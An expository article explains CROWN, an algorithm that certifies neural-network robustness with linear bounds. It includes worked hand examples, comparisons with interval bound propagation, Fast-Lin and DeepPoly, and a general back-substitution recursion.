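# CROWN: certifying neural network robustness with linear bounds

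## What it means to certify a neighbourhood of an input

CROWN is an algorithm that computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on a neural network's outputs that hold for every input within a given distance of a chosen one. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to certify classifiers, which means proving that no change to a particular image within that distance can alter the classifier's decision.

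### Networks, perturbations and balls

The simplest networks that CROWN handles are feed-forward networks. Such a network is a stack of layers, and each layer does two things to the list of numbers it receives. It applies an affine map, which multiplies the list by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function σ, to each resulting number separately. The last layer usually stops after the affine map, so a network with three layers computes

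f(x) = W₃ σ(W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Training sets the weights and biases, and by the time anyone verifies the network they are constants. One of the most common activation functions is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(y) = max(y, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Each ReLU is therefore either on or off, and as long as no ReLU switches, the whole network is a single affine map. All the difficulty of verification comes from the switching. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a small example, a network with three ReLUs that computes the larger of two numbers:

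max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

In an image classifier, the input is the list of colour values, the output is one score per class, and the decision is the class with the highest score. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to change the decision. In photographs, the perturbation can be too small to see.

A classifier is robust near a given picture if its decision stays the same for all nearby pictures, whether or not that decision is correct. This property doesn't require a mathematical definition of which pictures show a dog. Proving that a classifier is right about every picture would require one, and Bollig points out that nobody can write it down.

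"Near" does need a definition. For a change d = (d₁, …, dₙ) and a number p ≥ 1, the ℓp norm is

‖d‖p = (|d₁|^p + … + |dₙ|^p)^(1/p),

and the ℓp ball of radius ε around x₀ contains every x with ‖x − x₀‖p ≤ ε. With p = 2 this is ordinary Euclidean distance. As p grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and the ℓ∞ norm is simply the largest |dᵢ|, so an ℓ∞ ball limits the change in each coordinate separately.

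A certified radius means little without the norm and the size of the image. For example, a 64×64 colour image has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values. If these lie between 0 and 1, an ℓ2 radius of 0.3 allows a change spread evenly over them to move each by 0.3/√12,288, or about 0.7/255. Image files usually store each colour in 256 levels, so this is less than one level. For a 512×512 image, with 786,432 values, the same radius allows about 0.09/255 per value. Changing k values by one level each gives an ℓ2 distance of √k/255, so a radius of 0.3 allows 5,852 such changes, which is nearly half the values of the small image and under 1% of those of the large one. It also allows a single value to change by 76 levels. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 excludes that last change, but it allows all 12,288 values of the small image to change by eight levels at once, an ℓ2 distance of about 3.5.

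### The question as a minimum

Suppose the network assigns x₀ to class c. For any other class j, the margin g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) is the score of c minus the score of j. Class c scores higher than j throughout the ball exactly when the minimum of g over the ball is greater than zero. A classifier with ten classes has nine such minima to check. The subtraction is linear, so a verifier can merge it into the weights of the last layer. *Fast and Complete* (2020) therefore states the problem as proving that a network with one output satisfies f(x) ≥ 0 throughout a region.

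An attack searches the ball for a point where the margin is negative. If it finds one, the network is not robust there. If it finds none, the network may still not be robust, because every margin the attack computes is at or above the minimum, and the minimum may be at a point it never tried. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a small convolutional network, an image of a handwritten eight and perturbations of size 0.1. The attack was projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that most worsens the network's answer and pulls the image back into the ball whenever it leaves. After 200 steps and 10 random restarts, the network still classified the worst image found as an eight. Exhaustive search found another image within the permitted perturbation that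 the network classified as a two.

Computing the minimum exactly would remove the doubt, but the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gave the original argument for the problem of deciding whether some input that satisfies one set of linear constraints produces an output that satisfies another. The search for a counterexample is a case of this problem. NP-complete means that a computer can quickly check evidence for a "yes" answer, and that an algorithm that is fast on every instance would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that have none known.

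The argument encodes a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, in a network. The puzzle lists clauses, each demanding that at least one of three statements hold, and asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Write true as 1 and false as 0. Negation is then 1 − x, and a clause over q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which equals 1 if any of the three is 1 and equals 0 if none is. Adding up n clauses gives n only when all of them hold, so asking whether the network can output n amounts to solving the puzzle.

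The network must also keep its inputs from taking fractional values, and the first proof has an error in this step. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, fixed it with the expression ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also repaired the other half of the proof, the claim that a "yes" answer is quick to check. Katz and colleagues had used the input itself as the evidence, without showing that it can always be written down in reasonable space. Sälzer and Lange use the on/off pattern of the ReLUs instead. Once the pattern is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

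That repair can require a lot of computation, since n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ patterns. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which gives up to about 10⁹⁰ patterns. Their solver skips most of these, yet Zhang and colleagues report that it can take several hours to find the smallest adversarial change for one input to a network of that size. In the worst case, the problem is hard even for simpler architectures. Sälzer and Lange show that it stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it NP-complete for deep networks only four neurons wide. (Proving that no counterexample exists is the complementary problem, which *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows is coNP-hard already for two layers.) The worst case is not typical, however, because many ReLUs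 never switch in a small ball, and only those that do add patterns to check.

### Why a lower bound is enough

A neighbourhood can be certified without computing the exact minimum margin. An easier calculation can give a lower bound L, a number guaranteed to be no greater than that minimum. If L is positive, the minimum is positive too, so the decision cannot change within the neighbourhood.

The crudest example uses a limit on how fast the margin can change. If g never changes by more than K times the distance moved, it is at least g(x₀) − Kε throughout the ball. With g(x₀) = 2 and K = 10, every radius below 0.2 is safe. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) bases its analysis on estimating such constants for small regions. Multiplying the norms of the network's weight matrices also gives a valid K for the entire network, but Zhang and colleagues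 note that bounds of this kind can be very loose because they don't depend on what the ReLUs do.

A negative L is inconclusive, because there may be a counterexample or the bound may just be too loose. A method's certified radius for an input is the largest ε at which it can still prove that the decision is constant. The true safe radius is at least that large, and the size of any successful adversarial perturbation is an upper bound on it.

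A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound, so soundness alone doesn't show that a verifier is useful. Katz and colleagues proved their procedure both sound and complete, but its running time can grow exponentially. CROWN is sound but incomplete. It replaces the exact problem with a relaxed one that it can solve quickly, so it sometimes fails to certify a ball that is safe.

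Soundness in this sense is usually proved for exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. A strict guarantee requires rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. *InTAct* (2025), a paper on networks that learn a series of tasks, acknowledges this but treats the rounding errors as negligible for its purposes. They might matter for a certificate whose margin is barely above zero.

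CROWN's guarantee is also deterministic. If the bound is positive, no input in the ball changes the decision. Randomised smoothing, the main alternative for large models, certifies the majority decision over many noisy copies of the input, and its certificates have a small stated probability of being wrong.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the way to get a sound bound on a whole network with the least computation. It computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, working forward from the input to the output. At an affine layer with weight matrix W and bias b, IBP describes the incoming intervals by their midpoints μ and half-widths r. The outgoing midpoints are Wμ + b and the outgoing half-widths are |W|r, where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. At a ReLU, IBP applies the function to both ends of the interval, which is valid because ReLU never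 decreases. Gowal and colleagues estimate that IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

*CERTPHASH*, a paper on certified image hashing by Yang, Liu and colleagues, illustrates the method with a chain of three single-neuron layers. The weights are 2, 3 and 4, with ReLUs between the layers and no biases. The input can lie anywhere in [−1, 2].

| Step | Lower limit | Upper limit |
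|---|---|---|
| Input | −1 | 2 |
| Multiply by 2 | −2 | 4 |
| ReLU | 0 | 4 |
| Multiply by 3 | 0 | 12 |
| ReLU | 0 | 12 |
| Multiply by 4 | 0 | 48 |

The output lies in [0, 48]. A ReLU's pre-activation bounds are the limits on its input, here [−2, 4] for the first ReLU and [0, 12] for the second. The first interval includes both negative and positive numbers, so the first ReLU may be on or off within the region, and its neuron is called unstable. The second ReLU's input is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged.

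The answer is exact in this chain because each quantity enters the calculation once. An input of 2 gives 48, and any negative input gives 0. But if x lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic computes x − x by subtracting [0, 1] from [0, 1] and returns [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0. It doesn't track that both intervals describe the same number, so it allows the first x to be 0 while the second is 1. This is usually called the dependency problem, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) shows it in a tiny network that adds −x to x.

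Bounding two class scores separately can give a loose bound on the margin between them, because it ignores that both scores depend on the same neurons. Suppose a hidden neuron h lies in [0, 1] and two classes have scores 3h + 1 and 3h. The margin is always 1, but the separate bounds are [1, 4] and [0, 3], which give a lower bound on the margin of 1 − 3 = −2. Because this is negative, it can't certify that the first class always scores higher. Gowal and colleagues merge the subtraction into the last layer before computing bounds. The margin becomes 0·h + 1, and the interval calculation returns exactly 1.

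Merging helps only at the last layer. If both inputs to the network for max(x₁, x₂) lie in [0, 1], then ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂) also lie in [0, 1], and ReLU(−x₂) is 0. IBP therefore returns [0, 2], although the output never exceeds 1. An output of 2 would need x₂ to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second. Every further layer can add such slack, and on a network not trained for IBP the final interval is often too wide to prove anything. CROWN reduces this slack by tracing linear expressions back to the input, so that terms in the same variable can cancel before the input ranges are substituted.

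### Perceptual hashes

The same question arises for networks that do not classify, such as those that compute perceptual hashes. A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image so that similar-looking images get nearby codes. Platforms use these codes to screen uploads against a database of known illegal images, notably of child sexual abuse. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, Facebook's PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash are the best-known systems. Two images match when the distance between their codes is at most a fixed threshold. An evasion attack alters an image in the database so that its new code is farther than the threshold from its stored code and the filter misses it. Someone can also alter a different image so that its code falls within the threshold of a hash it should not match. This is called a collision, and it could get a harmless picture blocked. To certify an image against evasion,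 a verifier must show that the threshold minus the distance between the original and altered codes is at least zero everywhere in the ball, which again requires a lower bound on a minimum. Yang and colleagues used CROWN as a verifier for their certified perceptual hash.

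## A two-neuron network certified by hand

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to show every step of CROWN:

y₁ = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 6

y₂ = 4x₁ − 3x₂

f = ReLU(y₁) − ReLU(y₂) + 3.

The inputs range over the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 around (0, 0), which contains every point with x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. At the centre, y₁ is 6 and y₂ is 0, so f is 9. The task is to prove that f > 0 everywhere in the ball.

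### Bounds on the hidden neurons

CROWN first computes pre-activation bounds, because the lines that replace a ReLU depend on the range of values its input can take. Here y₁ and y₂ are linear in the inputs, so their bounds are exact.

Moving the input from the centre by d = (d₁, d₂) changes y₁ by 3d₁ + 4d₂. A step of a given length increases y₁ the most in the direction (3, 4). The vector (3, 4) has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so a step in that direction increases y₁ by 5 times its length. The opposite step decreases y₁ by the same amount. Steps in the ball have length at most 1, so y₁ lies in [6 − 5, 6 + 5] = [1, 11]. The coefficients of y₂, (4, −3), also have length 5, so y₂ lies in [−5, 5].

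For other balls, a different norm of the coefficients replaces their length. Hölder's inequality states that

|a·d| ≤ ‖a‖q ‖d‖p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1,

and for every a there is a step d that makes the two sides equal. The ℓq norm is known as the dual of the ℓp norm. For p = 2 the dual exponent is also 2. In an ℓ∞ ball, every coordinate can move by the full radius at once, so the absolute values of the coefficients add up. That is the ℓ1 norm, 3 + 4 = 7, and y₁ would lie in [−1, 13]. In an ℓ1 ball, the coordinates share one budget, and the worst step spends all of it on the largest coefficient. The dual norm is then ℓ∞, and y₁ would lie in [2, 10].

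### Replacing a ReLU by two lines

Since y₁ is at least 1, the first ReLU is always on, and CROWN replaces ReLU(y₁) with y₁ with no error. If y₁ were never positive, CROWN would replace ReLU(y₁) with 0, also with no error. Only the second ReLU is unstable, so CROWN approximates only that one.

For an unstable neuron with pre-activation bounds l < 0 < u, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u):

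ReLU(y) ≤ u/(u − l) · (y − l).

The ReLU's graph is flat and then rises, so between y₂ = l and y₂ = u it never goes above the line joining its endpoints. With l = −5 and u = 5, that line is 0.5y₂ + 2.5. It equals the ReLU at both endpoints and is furthest from it at y₂ = 0, where the line gives 2.5 and the ReLU gives 0.

The lower line goes through the origin:

ReLU(y) ≥ a·y, for any slope a between 0 and 1.

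The product a·y is at most y when y is positive and at most 0 when y is negative, so every slope in this range is valid. CROWN can choose a separate slope for each neuron.

Interval arithmetic uses two horizontal lines instead, at 0 and at u. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania call this the rectangle relaxation. For y₂, the rectangle is 10 wide and 5 high, with area 50. The region between CROWN's two lines has area 25 for any slope a. A linear program can impose the lower lines of slope 0 and slope 1 together, which leaves a triangle of area 12.5, but solving linear programs takes much longer than propagating lines.

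### The sign of the outgoing weight

In the formula for f, ReLU(y₂) has the weight −1. The larger ReLU(y₂) is, the smaller f becomes, so a lower bound on f needs an upper bound on ReLU(y₂). CROWN therefore uses the upper line here:

f ≥ y₁ − (0.5y₂ + 2.5) + 3 = y₁ − 0.5y₂ + 0.5.

Multiplying an inequality by a positive number preserves its direction, and multiplying by a negative number reverses the direction. CROWN's general rule for a lower bound on the output is therefore to take the lower line of each neuron with a positive coefficient and the upper line of each neuron with a negative one. For an upper bound, it does the opposite.

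Reversing the rule would produce false certificates. Using the lower line of slope 0 would give a "lower bound" on f of y₁ + 3, which is at least 4 throughout the ball, but f is about 1.93 at the point (0.14, −0.99). This mistake is easy to make, and it appears on one slide of *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2021), a set of slides by CROWN's first author.

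### Substituting back to the input

Inserting the intervals for y₁ and y₂ at this stage would give f ≥ 1 − 2.5 + 0.5 = −1, which proves nothing. CROWN first replaces y₁ and y₂ by their definitions:

f ≥ (3x₁ + 4x₂ + 6) − 0.5(4x₁ − 3x₂) + 0.5 = x₁ + 5.5x₂ + 6.5.

Most of the x₁ terms cancel, since 3x₁ − 2x₁ leaves only x₁. The dual norm then gives the minimum of the remaining expression over the ball. The coefficients (1, 5.5) have length √31.25, so

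f ≥ 6.5 − √31.25 ≈ 0.91.

This is positive, so f > 0 for every input in the ball.

Replacing each layer's variables with expressions in the previous layer's variables is called back-substitution. Turning the final expression into a number is called concretisation. DeepPoly, a closely related verifier, also uses back-substitution, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains.

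The substitution is exact in this network because y₁ and y₂ equal the expressions that replace them. In a deeper network, going back one more layer means relaxing another layer of ReLUs, which loosens the expression. *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes a trade-off between this loosening and the more exact domain over which the verifier can then concretise the expression. In this network, going back to the input changes the domain from a pair of separate intervals at the hidden layer to the input ball itself.

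### Comparison with intervals and the true minimum

With the same exact bounds on y₁ and y₂, interval arithmetic puts ReLU(y₁) in [1, 11] and ReLU(y₂) in [0, 5]. The lower bound on f is then 1 − 5 + 3 = −1. (Plain IBP, which would first enclose the ball in the square [−1, 1]², does worse still and gives −4.)

The network is small enough to find the true minimum by checking the two states of the second ReLU:

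- If y₂ ≤ 0, then f = y₁ + 3, which is at least 4.
- If y₂ ≥ 0, then f = y₁ − y₂ + 3 = −x₁ + 7x₂ + 9. The minimum of this expression over the ball is 9 − √50 ≈ 1.93, at about (0.14, −0.99). There y₂ is about 3.54, so the ReLU is indeed on.

The true minimum is therefore about 1.93, and CROWN's bound is about 1.02 below it.

Interval arithmetic and CROWN lose precision in different places. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) are perpendicular and equally long, so the input ball maps to a disc of radius 5 around (6, 0) in the (y₁, y₂) plane. Interval arithmetic replaces this disc with the square around it, and its bound of −1 comes from the corner (1, 5), which no input in the ball reaches. The disc meets the two sides of the square at that corner only at (1, 0) and (6, 5), and f is 4 at both points.

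CROWN keeps the disc but replaces the ReLU with a line. Its lower bound on f is smallest at about (−0.18, −0.98), where ReLU(y₂) is 2.24 and the upper line gives 3.62. The true value of f there is 2.29. No other straight line above the ReLU would give a better bound in this network, so closing the gap would require treating the ReLU's on and off cases separately.

### Larger balls

For a ball of radius ε, y₁ lies in [6 − 5ε, 6 + 5ε] and y₂ lies in [−5ε, 5ε], so the first ReLU stays active as long as ε is at most 1.2. The second ReLU's upper line becomes 0.5y₂ + 2.5ε, and repeating the calculation gives the following bounds.

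| Method | Lower bound on f | Positive for ε below |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals after the exact first layer | 9 − 10ε | 0.90 |
| CROWN | 9 − (2.5 + √31.25)ε ≈ 9 − 8.09ε | 1.11 |
| True minimum | 9 − √50·ε ≈ 9 − 7.07ε | 1.27 |

The true safe radius exceeds 1.2, so the last row needs a separate check for inputs that turn the first ReLU off. ReLU(y₁) is at least 0 and at least y₁, so f is at least 3 where y₂ ≤ 0. Everywhere else, f is at least y₁ − y₂ + 3, which is at least 9 − √50·ε. At ε = 9/√50 ≈ 1.27, the point (0.18, −1.26) gives y₁ = 1.5 and y₂ = 4.5, so f is 0 and the property fails.

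CROWN thus certifies about 87% of the true safe radius, and interval bounds certify about 71%. The certified radii are easy to find here because each bound is a linear function of ε. In larger networks the slopes also change with ε, so Zhang and colleagues find the radius by repeatedly testing values of ε.

### The upper bound and the choice of slope

An upper bound on f needs a lower bound on ReLU(y₂), so the sign rule now picks the lower line, whose slope a is free:

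f ≤ y₁ − a·y₂ + 3 = (3 − 4a)x₁ + (4 + 3a)x₂ + 9.

The coefficients have length 5√(1 + a²), so the upper bound is 9 + 5√(1 + a²). Three choices give:

| Slope a | Upper bound on f |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 14.59 |
| 1 | 16.07 |

The true maximum is 14, at (0.6, 0.8), where y₁ is 11 and y₂ is 0. Interval arithmetic also gives 11 − 0 + 3 = 14, as does CROWN with slope 0. With slope 1, CROWN's bound is looser than the interval bound, even though both methods start from the same pre-activation bounds.

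Zhang and colleagues choose the slope by a simple rule: 1 if u ≥ |l|, and 0 otherwise. The aim is to minimise the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is

a·l²/2 + (1 − a)·u²/2.

This is linear in a, so its minimum is at one of the two extremes. But for y₂, u and |l| are both 5, so the area is 12.5 for every slope. The rule breaks the tie in favour of slope 1, the worst choice for this bound. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, would do better because it gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, here 0.5. The rule is only a heuristic, because the area is computed for one neuron without considering how that neuron's input combines with the rest of the network. Later verifiers optimise the slopes instead. The lower bound of 0.91 doesn't depend on a, because it uses only the upper line.

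A slightly deeper network shows the same effect more strongly. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, work through a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLUs each and one output, over an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2. They set all free slopes to 0 and obtain these output ranges:

| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
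|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −56 | 32 |
| CROWN | −42 | 24.3 |
| Exact | −33 | 18.89 |

CROWN's bounds are clearly tighter on both sides. But one neuron in the first hidden layer has pre-activation bounds of −10 and 18, and since 18 exceeds 10, the 2018 rule would give it slope 1. Changing only that slope moves CROWN's lower limit from −42 to −66, which is looser than the interval result. All of these bounds are sound, so a verifier can compute several and keep the tightest.

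On trained networks, CROWN tends to prove more than interval bounds do. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on 30 verification problems for networks that recognise handwritten digits, and CROWN proved six while interval bounds proved none.

### The general recursion

In a deeper network, a neuron can affect the output along several paths, so the sign rule applies to the neuron's total coefficient in the current linear bound. In the network of Marzari and colleagues, the neuron with bounds −10 and 18 feeds the next layer through the weights −2 and 1. After CROWN has relaxed that next layer, the neuron's total coefficient in the lower bound is 2.75. Because this is positive, CROWN uses the lower line.

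The main theorem of Zhang and colleagues states the procedure for any number of layers. Let the network have m layers with weight matrices W₁, …, Wₘ and bias vectors b₁, …, bₘ. For each hidden neuron, write the upper line as α_U(y + β_U) and the lower line as α_L(y + β_L). The α are slopes, and the β shift the line sideways. For example, 0.5y₂ + 2.5 is 0.5(y₂ + 5), so α_U = 0.5 and β_U = 5. For output number j and every x in the ball,

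f_j(x) ≥ Ω₀x + Ω₁(b₁ + Θ₁) + … + Ωₘ(bₘ + Θₘ).

Each Ωₖ is a row of coefficients, which the recursion computes from the last layer to the first:

Ωₘ = (0, …, 1, …, 0), with the 1 in position j,

Ωₖ₋₁ = (ΩₖWₖ) ⊙ ωₖ₋₁, for k = m, m − 1, …, 1.

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication of two rows. Multiplying by Wₖ carries the bound back through an affine map, and multiplying by ωₖ₋₁ carries it through the activation functions. The row ωₖ₋₁ holds one slope for each neuron of layer k − 1. That slope is α_L if the neuron's entry in ΩₖWₖ is zero or positive, and α_U if the entry is negative. The vector Θₖ₋₁ holds each neuron's β, taken from the same line as its slope. The input has no activation function, so ω₀ contains only ones. The last layer has none either, so Θₘ is zero.

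Applied to the two-neuron network, which has m = 2, W₂ = (1, −1) and b₂ = 3, the recursion runs as follows:

1. Ω₂ = 1, so Ω₂W₂ = (1, −1).
2. The first entry is positive and the second negative, so ω₁ = (1, 0.5) and Θ₁ = (0, 5).
3. Multiplying entry by entry gives Ω₁ = (1, −0.5).
4. Multiplying by W₁, whose rows are (3, 4) and (4, −3), gives Ω₀ = (1, 5.5).
5. The constants are Ω₁(b₁ + Θ₁) = 6 − 2.5 and Ω₂b₂ = 3, which add up to 6.5.

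The result is x₁ + 5.5x₂ + 6.5, as before. For the upper bound, Zhang and colleagues write Λ, λ and Δ in place of Ω, ω and Θ. The recursion is the same except that it uses α_U and β_U for the positive entries and α_L and β_L for the negative ones.

The dual norm then turns both expressions into numbers. Over the ℓp ball of radius ε around x₀, with 1/p + 1/q = 1, the output lies between

γ_L = −ε‖Ω₀‖q + Ω₀x₀ + Ω₁(b₁ + Θ₁) + … + Ωₘ(bₘ + Θₘ)

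and

γ_U = ε‖Λ₀‖q + Λ₀x₀ + Λ₁(b₁ + Δ₁) + … + Λₘ(bₘ + Δₘ).

The recursion needs pre-activation bounds for every hidden layer, and only those of the first layer follow directly from the ball. CROWN computes the rest layer by layer, starting with the second, by treating each neuron as the output of a shorter network and running the same recursion on it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, call this the simplest and tightest way to get these bounds. It also takes up most of the computation. According to Zhang and colleagues, in a network with m layers of n neurons each, bounding the last layer takes on the order of mn³ operations, and bounding all layers takes on the order of m²n³. Marzari and colleagues save time in their example by computing the intermediate bounds with interval arithmetic. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably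 Robust Neural Networks* (2021) proposes going back only a fixed number of layers and then inserting linear bounds already computed for the layer reached.

Once the intermediate bounds are known, CROWN's backward pass resembles the one that computes gradients during training, and Li and colleagues report a similar running time. The two passes give the same result when the ball shrinks to a single point where no ReLU input is exactly zero. Every ReLU is then stable, so its upper and lower bounding lines are the same, and Λ₀ and Ω₀ both equal the gradient. Zhang therefore describes CROWN as a generalised gradient.

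### Why the bound is sound

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, prove soundness by keeping one inequality true throughout the computation. It starts as the trivial statement that the output is at least itself. Each step then replaces part of the right-hand side in one of two ways:

- At an affine map, CROWN inserts the definition of the layer. The two sides are equal, so nothing changes.
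- At an activation function, CROWN inserts a line. The sign rule guarantees that each coefficient times its line is no greater than the same coefficient times the true activation. Adding these inequalities over all neurons preserves their direction.

Once the right-hand side depends only on the input, it is a linear function that is at most f everywhere in the ball. Its minimum over the ball is therefore a lower bound on the minimum of f, and the dual norm gives this lower bound exactly.

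The second kind of step relies on the pre-activation bounds, because a line is guaranteed to lie on the correct side of the ReLU only between l and u. The bounds for the first layer are exact. If the bounds for all earlier layers are valid, so are the lines built on them, and the recursion gives valid bounds for the next layer. By induction, the bounds are valid for every layer. George and colleagues use this kind of induction in Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step by computer, to show that if the rule for each operation is sound, so is the result for the network built from them.

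Pre-activation bounds that are too wide are still sound, but they can make the proof fail. If CROWN used [−7, 7] for y₂, the interval that plain IBP gives, the upper line would be 0.5y₂ + 3.5. The lower bound on f would fall by 1, to −0.09, which is valid but certifies nothing. Bounds that are too narrow can make the result unsound. If a verifier wrongly took y₂ to lie in [−5, 3], its upper line would give 3.75 at y₂ = 5, where the ReLU gives 5. Marzari and colleagues deliberately accept this risk in their proposed method, which estimates the intermediate bounds from random inputs. This makes the bounds narrower, but the guarantee then holds only with a stated probability.

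Rounding can affect the network as well as the verifier. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision. A network that contains such a sum can behave differently when deployed on other hardware, so a proof about the network as written on paper may not apply to the deployed version. In the two-neuron network no number exceeds 17, so rounding errors are far smaller than the margin of 0.91.

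## The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of the 2018 CROWN paper

Zhang and colleagues tested CROWN on image classifiers with up to about 10,000 hidden neurons. Some classify the handwritten digits in MNIST, which are 28×28 greyscale images, and the others classify the 32×32 colour photographs in CIFAR-10, which show ten kinds of object. They compared CROWN mainly with Fast-Lin, which four of the five authors had published earlier the same year.

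### From Fast-Lin to CROWN

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). Because the slope is the same whichever line the sign rule picks, the upper and lower bounds on the output have the same input coefficients and differ only in their constants. A single backward pass therefore gives both bounds. Wong and Kolter had already derived the same layer-by-layer procedure from the dual of a linear program.

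CROWN lets the upper and lower lines have different slopes. This requires tracking two sets of coefficients, but it allows the lower line to be fitted to each neuron. With Fast-Lin's slope, the area between the lower line and the ReLU is u|l|/2. CROWN's area rule, which picks slope 0 or 1, reduces this to l²/2 or u²/2, whichever is smaller. For a neuron with bounds −1 and 4, Fast-Lin's lower line has slope 0.8 and leaves an area of 2, while CROWN's has slope 1 and leaves 0.5. Such a neuron is active over most of its interval, so the line y closely matches the ReLU.

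As a side effect, the slope jumps between 0 and 1 when u crosses |l|. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) points out that a small change in a neuron's bounds can therefore change the output bounds a lot.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, independently developed nearly the same method, DeepPoly. They explain that it keeps only one lower line per neuron because keeping both would double the number of expressions to carry back for each neuron with a positive coefficient, giving 2ᵖ expressions for p such neurons. DeepPoly chooses between slopes 0 and 1 by the same area rule as CROWN, but picks 0 when they tie. For the two-neuron network, this would have given the exact upper bound of 14, whereas CROWN's rule gives 16.07.

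The two papers differ more in what they cover. Singh and colleagues describe the input region with an interval for each pixel instead of an ℓ2 ball. They also handle convolutional networks, and their implementation stays sound under floating-point rounding, which they say Fast-Lin does not. They could also certify images against rotation by splitting a range of angles into small pieces.

### Lines for smooth activation functions

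Fast-Lin works only for ReLU. CROWN's recursion needs nothing from an activation function except a valid line above it and a valid line below it, so Zhang and colleagues also worked out lines for tanh, arctan and the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−y)). All three curves are S-shaped. They are convex to the left of zero, where a chord lies above the curve and a tangent below it, and concave to the right, where the positions are reversed. This gives three cases:

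| Pre-activation bounds | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | Tangent at any point of the interval | Chord between the endpoints |
| Both negative | Chord between the endpoints | Tangent at any point of the interval |
| Opposite signs | Line from the left endpoint that touches the curve at some d ≥ 0 | Line from the right endpoint that touches the curve at some d ≤ 0 |

In the last case, the point d for the upper line solves

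(σ(d) − σ(l))/(d − l) = σ′(d).

This equation has no simple closed-form solution, so CROWN finds d by binary search. If d lies beyond u, the chord is a valid upper bound, so CROWN can use it.

For tanh between −1 and 1, CROWN's upper line touches the curve at about 0.46, and its two lines are 0.816y + 0.055 and 0.816y − 0.055. DeepPoly uses a simpler rule that gives both lines the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two endpoints, resulting in 0.42y + 0.342 and 0.42y − 0.342. CROWN's lines are 0.11 apart, compared with 0.68 for DeepPoly's. At y = 1, however, DeepPoly's upper line matches the curve's value of 0.76, while CROWN's is at 0.87. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* calls the two methods mathematically identical, but that is true only for ReLU networks, and even then not for ties.

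### Quadratic bounds

Zhang and colleagues also describe a variant that bounds the activation function by parabolas. For an unstable ReLU, one valid lower curve is

y(y − l)/(u − l),

which meets the ReLU at l, at 0 and at u. With bounds of −5 and 5, the area between this curve and the ReLU is about 4.2, compared with 12.5 for any of the straight lower lines. In the two-neuron network, it gives an upper bound of about 14.31, when the true maximum is 14.

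The difficulty is the last step. The dual norm gives the minimum of a linear function over a ball directly, but a quadratic function can have several local minima. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using upward-curving parabolas only as lower curves and keeping the upper lines straight. For a lower bound on the output, the resulting function is bowl-shaped, and projected gradient descent usually finds its minimum within a few steps. (The search does have to converge, because any point short of the minimum gives a "lower bound" that is too high.)

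In networks with more than one hidden layer, the substitution produces a quadratic function of an earlier layer's outputs, which the method then optimises over the intervals for those outputs. This discards the relations between neurons that back-substitution is meant to keep. Zhang and colleagues report experimental results for the quadratic variant only on two-layer networks.

### Searching for the certified radius

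The lower bound on a margin contains the term −ε‖Ω₀‖q. This term is not linear in ε, because Ω₀ depends on the slopes of the lines, the slopes depend on the pre-activation bounds, and these depend on ε. In the two-neuron network, the first neuron is always on at ε = 1, and its upper line has slope 1. At ε = 1.5, y₁ lies in [−1.5, 13.5] and the slope is 0.9, and at ε = 3 it is 0.7. In deeper layers, the pre-activation bounds are themselves calculated using such slopes, so there is no convenient formula for the largest safe ε.

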